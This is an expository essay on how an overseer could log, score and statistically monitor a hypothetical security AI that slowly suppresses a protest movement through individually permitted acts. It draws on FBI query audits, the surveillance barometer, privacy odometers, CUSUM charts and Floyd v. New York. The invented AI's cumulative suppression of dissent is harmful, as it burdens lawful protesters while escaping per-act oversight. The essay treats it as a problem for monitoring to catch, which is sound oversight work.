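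These totals leave out an unknown number of searches. The FBI's main system had a filter that let staff pick a person from a list of those in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's communications. Lawyers at the Justice Department's National Security Division learned of the filter in about August 2024 and later concluded that using it counted as a search. The system had never recorded when the filter was used, so the lawyers could not check or count past searches. They thought most had probably met the legal standard for a search, because each one narrowed an earlier search. But any searches for Americans had probably skipped the required approval and written justification. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to record each use.

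Examining the log could not have revealed this gap. The division's lawyers have no access to the system, and they have found problems of this kind by watching FBI staff use it. An overseer of a security AI should likewise watch the AI at work and test whether each of its functions creates a log entry.

The inspector general's report describes other weaknesses that would distort a sum of burdens. In 2021 the division found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90% of which were searches for Americans that staff had not marked as such. By 2024–25, lawyers found this error in only 0.6% of the searches they checked that were labelled non-American. Most of these errors seem to have been accidental, though an operator could also mislabel acts deliberately. German agencies' surveillance records also have gaps.

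The FBI also had trouble with the field where staff record their reasons for a search. At first, staff could choose a justification from a drop-down list, and the surveillance court doubted that this amounted to a statement of facts. Since late 2021, they have had to write their own explanation. Free text is better evidence about a single search, but it can't be added up across searches, so a security AI's log needs both a category and a written reason.

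Some sensitive searches, such as those involving politicians or journalists, need approval from the FBI's deputy director. The inspector general also wanted the FBI to record every request for these searches, including those the deputy director did not approve. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources and add no privacy protection, since only approved requests lead to searches. The inspector general disagreed, arguing that the record would show whether officials applied their standards consistently, and that a spreadsheet would be enough. The inspector general has the better argument, because a record of approvals alone doesn't show how selective reviewers were. The reviewers who approved all 105 of the invented AI's acts might have seen only those 105 proposals, or they might have seen 400 and rejected most of them.

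Even a complete count of searches would not show how much each one mattered. In one batch, FBI staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Those searches broke the rules, but they show how easily one decision can affect thousands of people. The official totals also count repeated searches for the same term only once, which is sensible for estimating how many people the FBI searched for but hides the burden on someone whose name staff looked up ten times.

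More recent problems remain partly secret. Section 702's authority lapsed in June 2026, according to Masnick and Cushing in *backdoor searches*. EPIC, a privacy group, says that a court order alone has kept the programme running since then. It is suing for the release of a court opinion said to describe "major compliance problems". Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law by withholding the opinion. The public therefore can't yet tell whether those problems affect the published counts.

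### Counting secret acts without revealing them

Some secrecy is legitimate. If a security AI published its watchlist, a real terrorist on it would know to change plans. US judges face a similar problem when they secretly order technology companies to hand over users' data. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that would let the public check that process without seeing the orders.

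When a judge issues an order, the court posts a cryptographic commitment on a public, append-only list. The commitment hides the order but prevents the judge from changing it later, so when the secrecy period ends, anyone can verify that the published order is the original. The police then post a zero-knowledge argument, which proves that a statement is true without revealing why. They can prove, for example, that the email address in their request to a company matches the one in a judge's order, while keeping the address secret.

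The totals come from secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data. Suppose three regional offices want to publish their total number of secret freezes but not their individual figures. Each office splits its number into two random-looking shares that add up to that number, then sends one share to each of two separate servers.

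| Office | Secret freezes | Share sent to server A | Share sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 61 | −57 |
| Centre | 9 | −20 | 29 |
| South | 2 | 35 | −33 |
| Total | 15 | 76 | −61 |

Each server publishes only its own total, and 76 − 61 gives the correct answer, 15. Neither server can compute any office's number unless the two combine their data. Frankle and colleagues used twelve servers, one for each regional appeals court. Their system could answer more complicated questions, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times. An overseer could use the same method to publish how many people had been on a watchlist for over a year.

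Publishing even this much carries some risk. In a quiet district, a gang that learned the local judge had approved an order might guess that police were watching it. A more serious problem, which Frankle and colleagues acknowledge, is that technology alone cannot force anyone to log honestly. They rely partly on each party seeing what the others do. If the police send a company a different request from the one they logged, the company can report them, but if the police and the company collude, they can leave the act out of the log.

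Account freezes are fairly easy to check, because banks keep their own records and customers notice when they can't pay. The overseer can compare the banks' totals with the log. Watchlist entries are harder to check, because people may never learn they are on the list, so the overseer would need separate figures from the airports that carry out the extra questioning.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The purposes include spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates. Companies and agencies that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the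 data that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The act would do little for the overseer of a system like the invented AI. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security. A police version might count as high-risk, but the act would not require its log to record which liberty an action restricted or for how long. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short. The invented AI took eight months to wear the movement down, so by the end its operators could have deleted the first two months of entries.

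Regulators and AI developers broadly agree that authorised people should be able to reconstruct what an agent did, both while it is working and afterwards. They have said less about who should be authorised.

### The log as a surveillance database

A complete log would itself be dangerous because it would list, in one place, the members of protest movements, their bank accounts, their travel and the state's suspicions about them. A future government or a hacker could use it to find the government's opponents.

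The security AI already holds most of the information in the log, because it needed it in order to act. Without a log, the AI would still have that information, but the overseer would not. However, the log also creates new risks. A field for the affected group may record political ties that the AI had no other reason to write down, and collecting thousands of entries in one place makes them easier to steal.

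Nian and colleagues suggest recording only what the rules require, removing names and encrypting the rest. They concede that they have not worked out how to reconcile detailed logs with data protection laws, which require organisations to collect as little personal data as possible. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose something more concrete, which is to encrypt the contents of each entry with a different key and keep them separate from the hash chain. An auditor investigating three acts out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the other 997. This works only while everyone cooperates, because the keys for each batch of entries derive from one master key, and a government that seized it could read the whole batch.

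Separate keys also don't help an overseer add up the burden on one person, because the overseer needs to know which entries concern the same person. The log could replace each name with a code, and a court could hold the list that matches codes to names. But codes are weak protection for well-known people. Anyone who knew that the movement's treasurer had lost access to an account on 3 March could find the matching code and then read every other entry under it. It would be safer to show the overseer's staff only totals by default and require a court's permission to open individual entries.

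The security AI should be able to add entries to the log but not read it. Otherwise it could treat a person's long history of freezes and delays as a reason for suspicion, and use that to justify more of them.

Old entries also need a time limit, but deleting one would break the hash chain. The overseer can instead destroy the entry's encryption key, which makes its contents unreadable but leaves its fingerprint in place. If the overseer saved the totals first, it can still compare this year's burden with the burden ten years ago after the names are gone.

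## Scoring each act and summing the burden

Some of those totals are simple counts, such as the number of days for which the AI froze accounts. To express the whole burden as one number, an overseer also has to decide how much a frozen account counts relative to a delayed march or a watchlist entry. The fullest attempt at such a sum is probably the surveillance barometer that the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg is developing, although it covers only surveillance.

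### How the surveillance barometer works

Michael Kilchling and Sabrina Ellebrecht describe the method in *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* (2026). It has six steps:

1. List the areas of life in which the state can gather private data, such as the home, communication and finances.
2. Find every legal power that lets police, prosecutors, customs or intelligence agencies gather such data.
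3. Score how severely each power interferes with basic rights.
4. Count how often the agencies use it.
5. Multiply the two scores.
6. Combine the results into indices for a region, a type of agency or a type of surveillance.

For the third step, the researchers took 18 factors from the Constitutional Court's case law, nine that make a power more severe and nine that are safeguards. They rated each power from 1 to 10 on every factor and then weighted the ratings.

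| Severity factor | Weight | Safeguard | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| How private the information is | 10 | Importance of the interest protected, or seriousness of the crime | 10 |
| Possible effect on third parties | 4 | Degree of threat or suspicion required | 10 |
| Use of retained data | 4 | Authorisation required | 5 |
| Maximum duration | 3 | Additional formal safeguards | 5 |
| Whether it covers past, present or future data | 3 | Protection for people who may refuse to testify | 3 |
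| Secrecy | 3 | Duty to erase the data after use | 3 |
| Role of the person targeted | 2 | Duty to notify the people affected | 2 |
| Method used | 1 | Duty to keep records | 1 |
| Aim of the measure | 1 | External control | 1 |
| Total | 31 | Total | 40 |

The ratings produce a severity score *S* and a safeguard score *M* for each power. The final intensity score is

*NI* = *S* − *S* × (0.15 × *M* / 10).

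Even perfect safeguards (*M* = 10) therefore reduce the score by only 15%. Kilchling and Ellebrecht explain that a secret search of someone's computer is a severe measure that usually comes with strict safeguards, while an automated request for a customer's details is a mild one with few. If safeguards could cancel out severity, the two measures might get similar scores.

German powers have a median severity score of 6.0 and a median safeguard score of 5.175. A power with both scores would have an intensity of 6.0 − 6.0 × (0.15 × 5.175 / 10), or about 5.53. The published median intensity, 5.448, is slightly lower because it is the median of the powers' individual intensities, which usually differs from an intensity calculated from the median scores.

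In the fourth step, the number of uses becomes a score from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, where each step up means multiplying the number of uses rather than adding to it. Poscher, Kilchling and Landerer (2022), in *Überwachungsbarometer für Deutschland*, an earlier draft of the method, proposed these bands:

| Uses per year | Under 10 | Under 50 | Under 100 | Under 200 | Under 500 | Under 1,000 | Under 2,000 | Under 10,000 | Under 30,000 | Over 30,000 |
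|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The power with an intensity of 5.53 gets a surveillance score of 5.53 × 1, or about 5.5 out of 100, if agencies use it five times a year. If they use it five million times a year, the score is 5.53 × 10, or about 55. The score is ten times as high for a million times as many uses.

### The results so far

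In its first full study for the German government, completed in 2025, the institute assessed over 3,200 legal powers and rated most of them moderately severe, according to the Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025). Intensity scores ranged from about 3.1 to 7.3. Safeguard scores varied more, from about 1.3 to 8.1, but the 15% limit on their effect means they change intensity only slightly. For a power with a severity of 6.0, intensity is 5.88 with the weakest safeguards found in Germany and 5.27 with the strongest.

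Federal powers look mild or heavy depending on whether the researchers average the scores or add them up. The average intensity of federal powers is below the overall average, and Saarland has the highest average of any state. But there are so many federal powers that their scores add up to more than double the totals for the states. Suppose a state has two powers scoring 6 each, and its parliament adds three milder ones scoring 3 each. The average falls from 6 to 4.2, while the total rises from 12 to 21. An overseer who looked at the average burden per act could miss a similar rise in the total, since a security AI could lower the average by adding hundreds of one-day permit delays.

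One legal provision often contains several variants with different conditions, and the researchers score each variant. This makes totals less reliable, because a parliament that splits one broad power into five narrower ones may raise the total without letting the police do anything new.

The study was also supposed to measure how often agencies use their powers, but it mostly failed to do so. According to *Monitoring*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, the intelligence services gave no figures, citing secrecy. Police case systems do not normally prompt officers to enter which legal power they are using, though Saarland has required this since 2021. Some agencies still compile their annual figures from paper files. Others have digital systems that could count automatically but have switched that function off, partly to prevent unlawful monitoring of staff performance.

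Some partial figures were available. For example, airlines sent the federal police more than 424 million passenger records in 2022. Hamburg had the most frequent telecommunications surveillance of any state, but the researchers did not establish whether its laws were the reason. heise online also criticised the study's assumption that each match between an internet address and a user revealed only one connection, although many customers can share an address.

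*A Tool for Democratic Transparency* (2026) announced the institute's public platform, which launched in May 2026. The platform lists 5,256 powers and reflects the law at the end of 2025, according to the Max Planck Society. The count is about 63% higher than in the 2025 study, but it also depends on which laws the researchers include and how finely they divide them, so surveillance powers may not have grown by that much. Intensity scores are due in the platform's second phase. Figures on actual use are planned for the third, if the agencies improve their records. Until then, the barometer provides little information about how German agencies use their powers.

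A security AI could avoid most of these gaps because software carries out its acts and can block each one until someone has entered the legal ground for it. Secrecy would remain a problem unless the law gave the overseer access to the complete log.

### What a logarithmic score conceals

Poscher and colleagues tested two ways of combining intensity with frequency. They multiplied intensity by the actual number of uses and divided by 1,000 in the linear version, and multiplied intensity by the frequency score in the banded version. They used figures for 2019 and an earlier set of 16 factors, so the intensities are not comparable with those from the 2025 study.

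| Measure | Uses | Intensity | Linear score | Banded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger data sent to federal police | 249,799,750 | 8.33 | 2,080,832 | 83.3 |
| Prosecutors' requests for account holders' details | 186,575 | 8.11 | 1,513 | 81.1 |
| Wiretaps in criminal cases | 18,225 | 5.31 | 97 | 47.8 |

On the linear scale, tripling the number of wiretaps would raise the total for these three measures by only about 0.01%. The main argument for the banded version is that it keeps rare but intrusive measures visible in the total. Kilchling and Ellebrecht argue that it matters whether police use a very intrusive measure 10 or 20 times, but not whether they use a mild one 100,001 or 100,500 times.

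They are right about an extra 499 uses, but the scale also conceals much larger changes. Requests for account holders' details were doubling about every 3.75 years in Germany, according to Poscher and colleagues. Prosecutors already made over 30,000 a year, so the frequency score for these requests was 10 and could not rise. A logarithmic scale with no upper limit would help only a little. If the frequency score were 1 + log₁₀(number of uses), an increase from one million uses to two million would double the burden but raise the score only from 7.0 to 7.3, or about 4%.

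Poscher and colleagues decided to keep using both versions for now. The overseer of a security AI should also publish the raw count of each kind of act, because any reader can see when a count has doubled.

### Testing the weights

The factors come from court rulings, but the court never gave them numerical weights, so the researchers chose their own. In a sensitivity check, the overseer repeats the calculation with other reasonable weights to see whether the conclusion changes.

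One result in the 2022 draft needs such a check. A prosecutor's request for an account holder's details had an intensity of 8.11, while a wiretap had only 5.31. Most people would probably rather the police knew where they bank than heard their phone calls. Weighting every factor equally changes the scores to about 7.3 and 5.4 but keeps the order the same.

The odd result therefore comes mainly from the ratings and the choice of factors. The account request got the highest ratings for the number of people whose data it could reach and for the lack of a judge's approval, and the draft averaged these with the privacy of the information. The later version scores safeguards separately. Varying only the weights can't reveal this kind of problem, so the overseer should also check by hand whether a few pairs of acts are in a sensible order.

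The researchers also used their judgement to set the 15% limit on how much safeguards can reduce a score, after trying different settings. Suppose power A has a severity of 7 and a safeguard score of 8, while power B has a severity of 6 and a safeguard score of 2. With the 15% limit, A scores 6.16 and B scores 5.82. With a 50% limit, A would score 4.2 and B 5.4. Someone who trusts legal safeguards will therefore rank the two powers differently from someone who doesn't.

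The same method applies to the invented security AI's 105 acts. Suppose it made 20 freezes, 4 permit delays and 15 watchlist entries in the first four months, and 11 freezes, 10 permit delays and 45 watchlist entries in the last four. The table shows the burden under three sets of weights.

| Points per freeze, delay and watchlist entry | First four months | Last four months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
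| 6, 5, 3 | 185 | 251 | +36% |
| 6, 5, 1 | 155 | 161 | +4% |
| 9, 5, 1 | 215 | 194 | −10% |

Whether the burden rose depends on how bad it is to be on the watchlist. An overseer who published only the first row would be presenting an opinion about watchlists as a measurement. A better method is to ask a panel that includes protesters, judges and police officers what range of weights they consider reasonable, randomly draw thousands of sets of weights from that range, and publish the share in which the burden rose.

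If freezes, delays and watchlist entries all become more common, the total rises whatever positive weights the overseer chooses.

### Keeping a tally for each person

The barometer uses totals, which protects people's privacy. But as Poscher and colleagues acknowledge, totals can't show the burden on particular people or groups. Suppose a security AI freezes accounts for a total of 600 days in each of two towns. In one town, 600 people lose access to their money for a day each. In the other, five people lose access for 120 days each, and could lose their homes as a result.

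A per-person tally is a running total of the restrictions on each individual. After eight months, part of the tally for the invented country might look like this.

| Person | Days without access to an account | Days of delay to a march | Days on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movement's treasurer | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| An organiser | 0 | 9 | 210 |
| An ordinary supporter | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| A typical adult | 0 | 0 | 0 |

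The overseer should include the permit delay once in the count of acts, and in full in the tally of each person who would have marched. If the overseer divided the nine days among 300 active members, each would seem to have lost about 43 minutes, although each waited nine days.

The overseer also has to decide what to count for each person. Poscher and colleagues warn that when police tap several of one suspect's phones, some official statistics may count several measures and others one person. An overseer who combined the two figures could mistake a change in counting for a change in surveillance.

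A restriction that lasts twice as long may also deserve more than twice the weight. A family can often borrow money for a week, but after two months it may be unable to pay the rent. The press freedom index of Reporters Without Borders, one of the models for the barometer, used to score prison sentences this way. Two years counted for 20 points and four years for 60, so doubling the sentence tripled its weight. Ten years counted for almost as much as a killing. By contrast, the 2022 draft of the barometer gave a measure lasting up to 24 hours a duration rating of 5 and one lasting up to two weeks a rating of 6. If the overseer used those ratings for account freezes, a 14-day freeze would count only slightly more than a one-day freeze.

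### Privacy odometers and filters

In one branch of computer science, researchers can add up many small losses without choosing any weights. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for people whose data an organisation analyses. The organisation adds random noise to its results, so that each result is almost as likely whether or not any particular person's record is in the data. Formally, an analysis *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *x* and *y* that differ in one record and any set of results *R*,

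P[*A*(*x*) is in *R*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*y*) is in *R*] + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose people answer a survey about whether they support a protest movement, and a device makes each answer true with 75% probability and false otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a supporter as from anyone else. The privacy loss is the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln 3, or about 1.1. If the same person answers five times and says yes each time, that result is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely from a supporter. The loss is then ln 243, or about 5.5, which is five times the loss from one answer. Little doubt then remains that the person is a supporter, although a single yes leaves plenty.

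This is a precise version of the problem of permitted acts. Each question passes a privacy test on its own, but together they expose the person. The losses add exactly in this example because the probabilities multiply. In general, the total loss is at most the sum of the ε values.

Most theorems about such sums require the analyst to fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. Real analysts often decide what to ask, and how precise an answer they need, after seeing the previous result. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, developed two tools for this situation:

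- A privacy odometer shows, after each question, an upper limit on the privacy lost so far. It doesn't need a budget.
- A privacy filter starts with a budget and checks each new question against it. It stops the analysis before the total loss can exceed the budget.

They proved that adding up the ε values works for both tools, even when the analyst chooses each ε along the way. *DDUO* (2021), which presents a tool for tracking privacy loss while a program runs, points out that the limits are the same as if the analyst had fixed everything in advance.

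Simple addition usually overstates the loss, because random losses and gains partly cancel out. For 10,000 questions at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a limit of 100, while a more advanced theorem gives about 6.3, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. But Rogers and colleagues showed that the advanced formula can't be relied on when an analyst chooses the ε values along the way. A valid filter can still have a limit almost as good, but a valid odometer sometimes has to give a slightly worse one, because its figure must be correct whenever the analyst chooses to stop.

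A security AI also chooses each act based on earlier ones, so nobody can plan its total burden in advance. The overseer needs an odometer to track the burden on the population and a filter to protect each individual.

### Why liberty has no such unit

Differential privacy defines loss as how much more likely a result becomes because of one person's data, and the rule for adding losses can be proved from that definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of lost liberty, so nobody can prove that a freeze scored at 6 points and a permit delay scored at 5 add up to a loss of 11. When one act closes the last place to meet, the real loss is greater than the sum.

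Liberties also serve different purposes, and people value them differently. A shopkeeper may care most about access to a bank account, and a student about being able to march. The overseer can choose a weight for each liberty, but no fact would show that the weights are correct.

The burden score also depends on how people respond. Once the invented movement gives up holding marches, the AI has no more permits to delay, so the score falls just when suppression has succeeded. Reporters Without Borders faced a similar problem, because a government with total control of the media may not need to attack journalists. According to Poscher and colleagues, the organisation at the time calculated one score that included violence against journalists and another that left it out, then ranked each country by the worse of the two. Pohle (2019), in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*,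 proposed taking stock of people's freedoms instead of adding up surveillance. The overseer of a security AI can apply both ideas in part by publishing the number of protest applications next to the number of delays. If both fall to zero, the delays may have stopped only because people no longer apply.

### A scheme for the invented security AI

The security AI's log would contain real durations and outcomes, so its overseer could improve on the barometer in several ways.

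| What the barometer scores | What the overseer could use instead |
|---|---|
| Powers that exist in law | Acts in the log |
| The longest duration the law allows | The actual duration |
| Safeguards on paper | Safeguards that have worked, such as reviews that reversed an act |
| A frequency score from 1 to 10 | Plain counts and numbers of days |
| National and regional indices | Figures for each person, each group and the population |

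Suppose the overseer gives the treasurer's freeze a severity of 7 because it affected the movement's freedom of association as well as the money. A safeguard score of 4 reduces the intensity to 7 − 7 × (0.15 × 4 / 10), or 6.58. Multiplied by 12 days, that comes to about 79 points. If the permit delay has a severity of 6 and a safeguard score of 2, its intensity is 5.82, which comes to about 52 points over nine days.

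The watchlist is harder to score. With an intensity of 2, the organiser's 210 days on it would come to 420 points, far more than the freeze. But if the overseer counts only the four times airport staff questioned the organiser, the total is 8. The first figure may be too high for someone who rarely flies, and the second leaves out the fear of being on a list. This choice of unit matters more than any reasonable adjustment of the weights, so the overseer should publish both figures.

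The safeguard score should depend on evidence that the safeguard works. If the log has no record of the human reviewer ever rejecting or reversing anything, human review should not reduce the burden score.

The overseer can set hard limits on individuals without using weights, because days without access to an account can be added directly. Under the 20-day cap, a filter would check each proposed freeze before it began. If someone's account had been frozen for 12 days in the past year and the AI proposed another 14, the filter would allow no more than eight. Delays and watchlist entries would have their own limits, so a light burden of one kind would not leave room for a heavier burden of another.

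Unlike lost privacy in the mathematical model, days of freezing eventually drop out of the total, because the cap covers a rolling 365-day period. Someone raising money for terrorists could exploit the filter, knowing that after 20 days the AI could not freeze the account again for months. The AI would therefore need a way to ask a court for a longer freeze. The extra days would still count in the person's tally, and the overseer would publish the number of exceptions.

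The weighted total would track the cumulative burden on the population. Because the weights are open to dispute, a rise in the total should trigger a review only if it appears under most reasonable sets of weights.

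## Testing the log for slow growth and unequal impact

These totals vary by chance from week to week. The overseer has to detect a real rise while it is still small, without raising an alarm after every busy week. It also has to find out whom the AI's actions affect most.

### Catching a small rise with a CUSUM chart

Suppose the security AI imposes an average of 100 restrictions a week nationwide, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of weeks fall between 90 and 110. Then the average rises to 105 and stays there.

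The simplest alarm sounds when one week's count passes 130, three standard deviations above the average. If the counts follow a normal distribution, chance alone sets it off about once in 740 weeks, or 14 years. But even after the average rises to 105, each week's count has only a 0.6% chance of passing 130. The alarm takes about 161 weeks on average to sound, and by then the AI has imposed about 800 extra restrictions.

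A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, collects evidence over many weeks. Each week the overseer takes the new count, subtracts the baseline average and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *K*),

where *x*ₜ is this week's count, *μ* is the baseline average and *K* is the allowance. The alarm sounds when *S*ₜ passes a threshold.

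The allowance stops chance variation from building up. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that an allowance of half the rise the chart is meant to catch gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms. For a rise of 5 restrictions, the allowance is 2.5, or 0.25 standard deviations. A threshold of 80.1 restrictions, or 8.01 standard deviations, then gives about one false alarm in 740 weeks, the same rate as the one-week alarm.

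| Week | Restrictions | Restrictions − 102.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 97 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 103 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 110 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

None of these weeks comes close to 130 restrictions, but the total is rising. At an average of 105 restrictions a week, the CUSUM takes about 29 weeks to raise an alarm, and by then the AI has imposed about 145 extra restrictions.

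The one-week alarm still catches a sudden jump sooner. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares it with a CUSUM designed to catch a rise of one standard deviation. After a jump of three standard deviations, the one-week alarm takes 2.0 observations on average to signal, compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM. Many users therefore run both charts together and accept a few more false alarms.

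All these figures assume each week's count is independent of the last. Real restrictions come in clusters, because one investigation can produce freezes for months. A threshold of 80.1 would therefore cause more false alarms in practice. The overseer should test the threshold on old log entries before relying on it.

### How an updated baseline hides growth

A CUSUM with a rolling baseline can miss slow growth, just as a yearly alarm can. Suppose the average number of restrictions per week grows steadily by 5 every year, and the overseer compares each week with the average of the previous eight. Growth would put the expected count only about 0.4 above that baseline, far less than the allowance of 2.5. The chart would probably raise no alarm for ten years while the weekly average rose from 100 to 150. With the baseline fixed at 100, it would usually raise one within a year and a half.

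A baseline can also move through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose the alarm sounds when the average rises from 100 to 105, the operators point to a new terrorist group, and the overseer accepts 105 as normal. If the same thing happens at every further rise of 5, ten such decisions bring the average to 150. The overseer should therefore keep a second chart running from the original baseline.

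### Checking every week without more false alarms

If an overseer tests new data every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93% (1 − 0.95^52). A CUSUM makes false alarms rare, but it will eventually produce one if it runs for long enough. This may be acceptable if an alarm only starts an inquiry, but if an alarm could lead a court to suspend the system, the overseer needs a limit on the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm.

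*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequential test that works like a series of bets. Suppose a religious minority holds 10% of the invented country's bank accounts, and the operators claim that at most 10% of freezes fall on its members. The overseer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim. Whenever the AI freezes an account, the overseer multiplies the stake by 1.9 if the holder belongs to the minority and by 0.9 if not.

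If exactly 10% of freezes fall on the minority, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the overseer checks it. If seven of the first 20 freezes fall on the minority, the stake is 1.9⁷ × 0.9¹³, or about 22.7, so the overseer can reject the operators' claim.

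Years of fair treatment can shrink the betting test's stake to almost nothing, and a later change then takes a long time to show. A CUSUM cannot fall below zero, so a long fair period does not delay its response to a new rise. The CUSUM is therefore better for deciding when to investigate, while the betting test gives stronger support for an accusation.

### *Floyd v. City of New York*

Courts have used individual police records to see whom a police practice burdens, most famously in a case about stop and frisk. New York police officers briefly detained people on the street and often patted them down for weapons. Officers need "reasonable suspicion" to do this, which requires less evidence than an arrest. The New York police recorded 314,000 stops in 2004 and 686,000 in 2011.

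In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013), the federal judge Shira Scheindlin had to decide whether 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012 showed a pattern of violations. Examining 19 of them took weeks of testimony, so the court could not examine them all. It relied instead on the form officers had to complete after each stop, mostly by ticking boxes such as "furtive movements" or "high crime area".

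Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia law professor who was the plaintiffs' expert, assumed that every form was true and complete. He then sorted the stops into three categories:

- Apparently justified: the officer ticked one strong ground, such as signs of a drug deal, or a combination of weaker ones.
- Apparently unjustified: the officer ticked only one weak ground, such as "furtive movements".
- Ungeneralizable: the form did not contain enough information, for instance because the officer ticked only "other".

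About 200,000 stops were apparently unjustified, roughly 6% of those that did not begin with a radio call. Scheindlin considered this a minimum. Fagan counted a stop as justified if the officer ticked both "furtive movements" and "high crime area", even though stops were more likely to end in an arrest when officers left either box blank. Officers ticked "high crime area" on about 55% of forms, regardless of how much crime the area had. One officer ticked the same four boxes on 99% of his forms in a sample quarter.

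The share of apparently unjustified stops fell from 6.5% in 2004–2009 to 4.4% in 2010–2012. The city's experts saw steady improvement in how police used stops, but Scheindlin suspected that officers might simply have learned to fill in the form. This problem could be worse with a security AI, since a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything.

Fagan also used regressions, which estimate how one factor is related to an outcome while holding other measured factors constant. He found that police made more stops in areas of the city where more black and Hispanic people lived, even after he allowed for crime rates. Within areas, black and Hispanic people were more likely than white people to be stopped, even after he allowed for the area's racial make-up, crime, police numbers and social conditions. This was also true in areas with little crime and in mostly white areas.

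The outcomes of the stops also suggested unequal treatment. Police found weapons in 1.0% of stops of black people and 1.4% of stops of white people. With other factors held equal, the odds that a stop led to any further action, such as an arrest, were 8% lower for black people. Scheindlin concluded that officers were probably stopping black people on weaker suspicion than white people.

The city argued that 6% was too small a share to amount to a policy. Scheindlin replied that 6% was still 200,000 people, and that the true number was probably far higher. The city also suggested that many stops without an arrest had prevented a crime, but it could not produce an example at trial.

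The hardest dispute was about the benchmark, the racial make-up expected among people stopped by unbiased police. The city's experts used the race of known crime suspects. About 83% of them were black or Hispanic, close to the 87% among people stopped in 2011 and 2012. Fagan used the local population together with local crime rates.

Scheindlin chose Fagan's benchmark because 88% of stops led to no arrest or summons, and there was no reason to expect innocent people to resemble criminals. Only 13% of stops were based on a suspect's description, and the suspect's race was unknown for nearly 40% of crimes. She acknowledged that scholars disagree about the best benchmark and that the choice can change the result drastically. Her argument is convincing as long as most of the people stopped were innocent. The overseer of a security AI should be similarly wary of comparing the watchlist with the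 people the AI had already marked as suspicious, because that comparison would hide any bias in the marking.

In August 2013 Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated the ban on unreasonable searches and the right to equal protection. She ordered an independent monitor and a test of body-worn cameras. Later that year the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed her from the case because of an appearance of partiality. The ABA Journal reported that the city then sought a settlement, while police unions tried to keep the appeal alive. No higher court ruled on her statistical findings.

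Many of the stops were illegal, so strictly speaking they were not permitted acts. But supervisors let them through because they checked how many stops officers made, not whether the facts justified each one. The problem became clear only when somebody analysed millions of forms together.

Supervisors' approval is still poor evidence that a stop was lawful. In the first half of 2025, supervisors found 99% of stops lawful, while auditors found substantial non-compliance, according to the NYPD Monitor's *2025 End of Year Report* (2026). A later audit examined 603 stops by special units that look for illegal guns and make other proactive stops. Lane (2026) reported in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* that 91% of the people these units stopped were black or Hispanic. By the end of the year, 83% of the units' stops were lawful, compared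 with 94% for ordinary patrol officers, according to the Queens Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*.

### Contradictions in the EU's moderation database

The EU has built an even larger public log. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database for each moderation decision, such as removing a post. The platforms fill in the fields themselves, including whether software or a person made the decision.

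*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that platforms met the formal requirements but rarely added optional details, so many of the optional fields are nearly always empty. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of moderation during an election, notes that these gaps make the database less useful.

Some of the completed fields are hard to believe. X reported that it moderated content with no delay and that people made every detection and decision. On the other platforms, short delays go with heavy use of automation, so at least one of X's answers is probably wrong.

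Platforms must also publish periodic transparency reports, which researchers can compare with the database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but entered no fully automated decisions in the database.

The EU has since introduced common rules for the reports, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) still found contradictions between the reports and the database. The number of decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their terms of service should be the same in both, but often was not. The gap in reported automation was fairly small for Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat but very large for Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn, whose reports always showed more automation than the database did.

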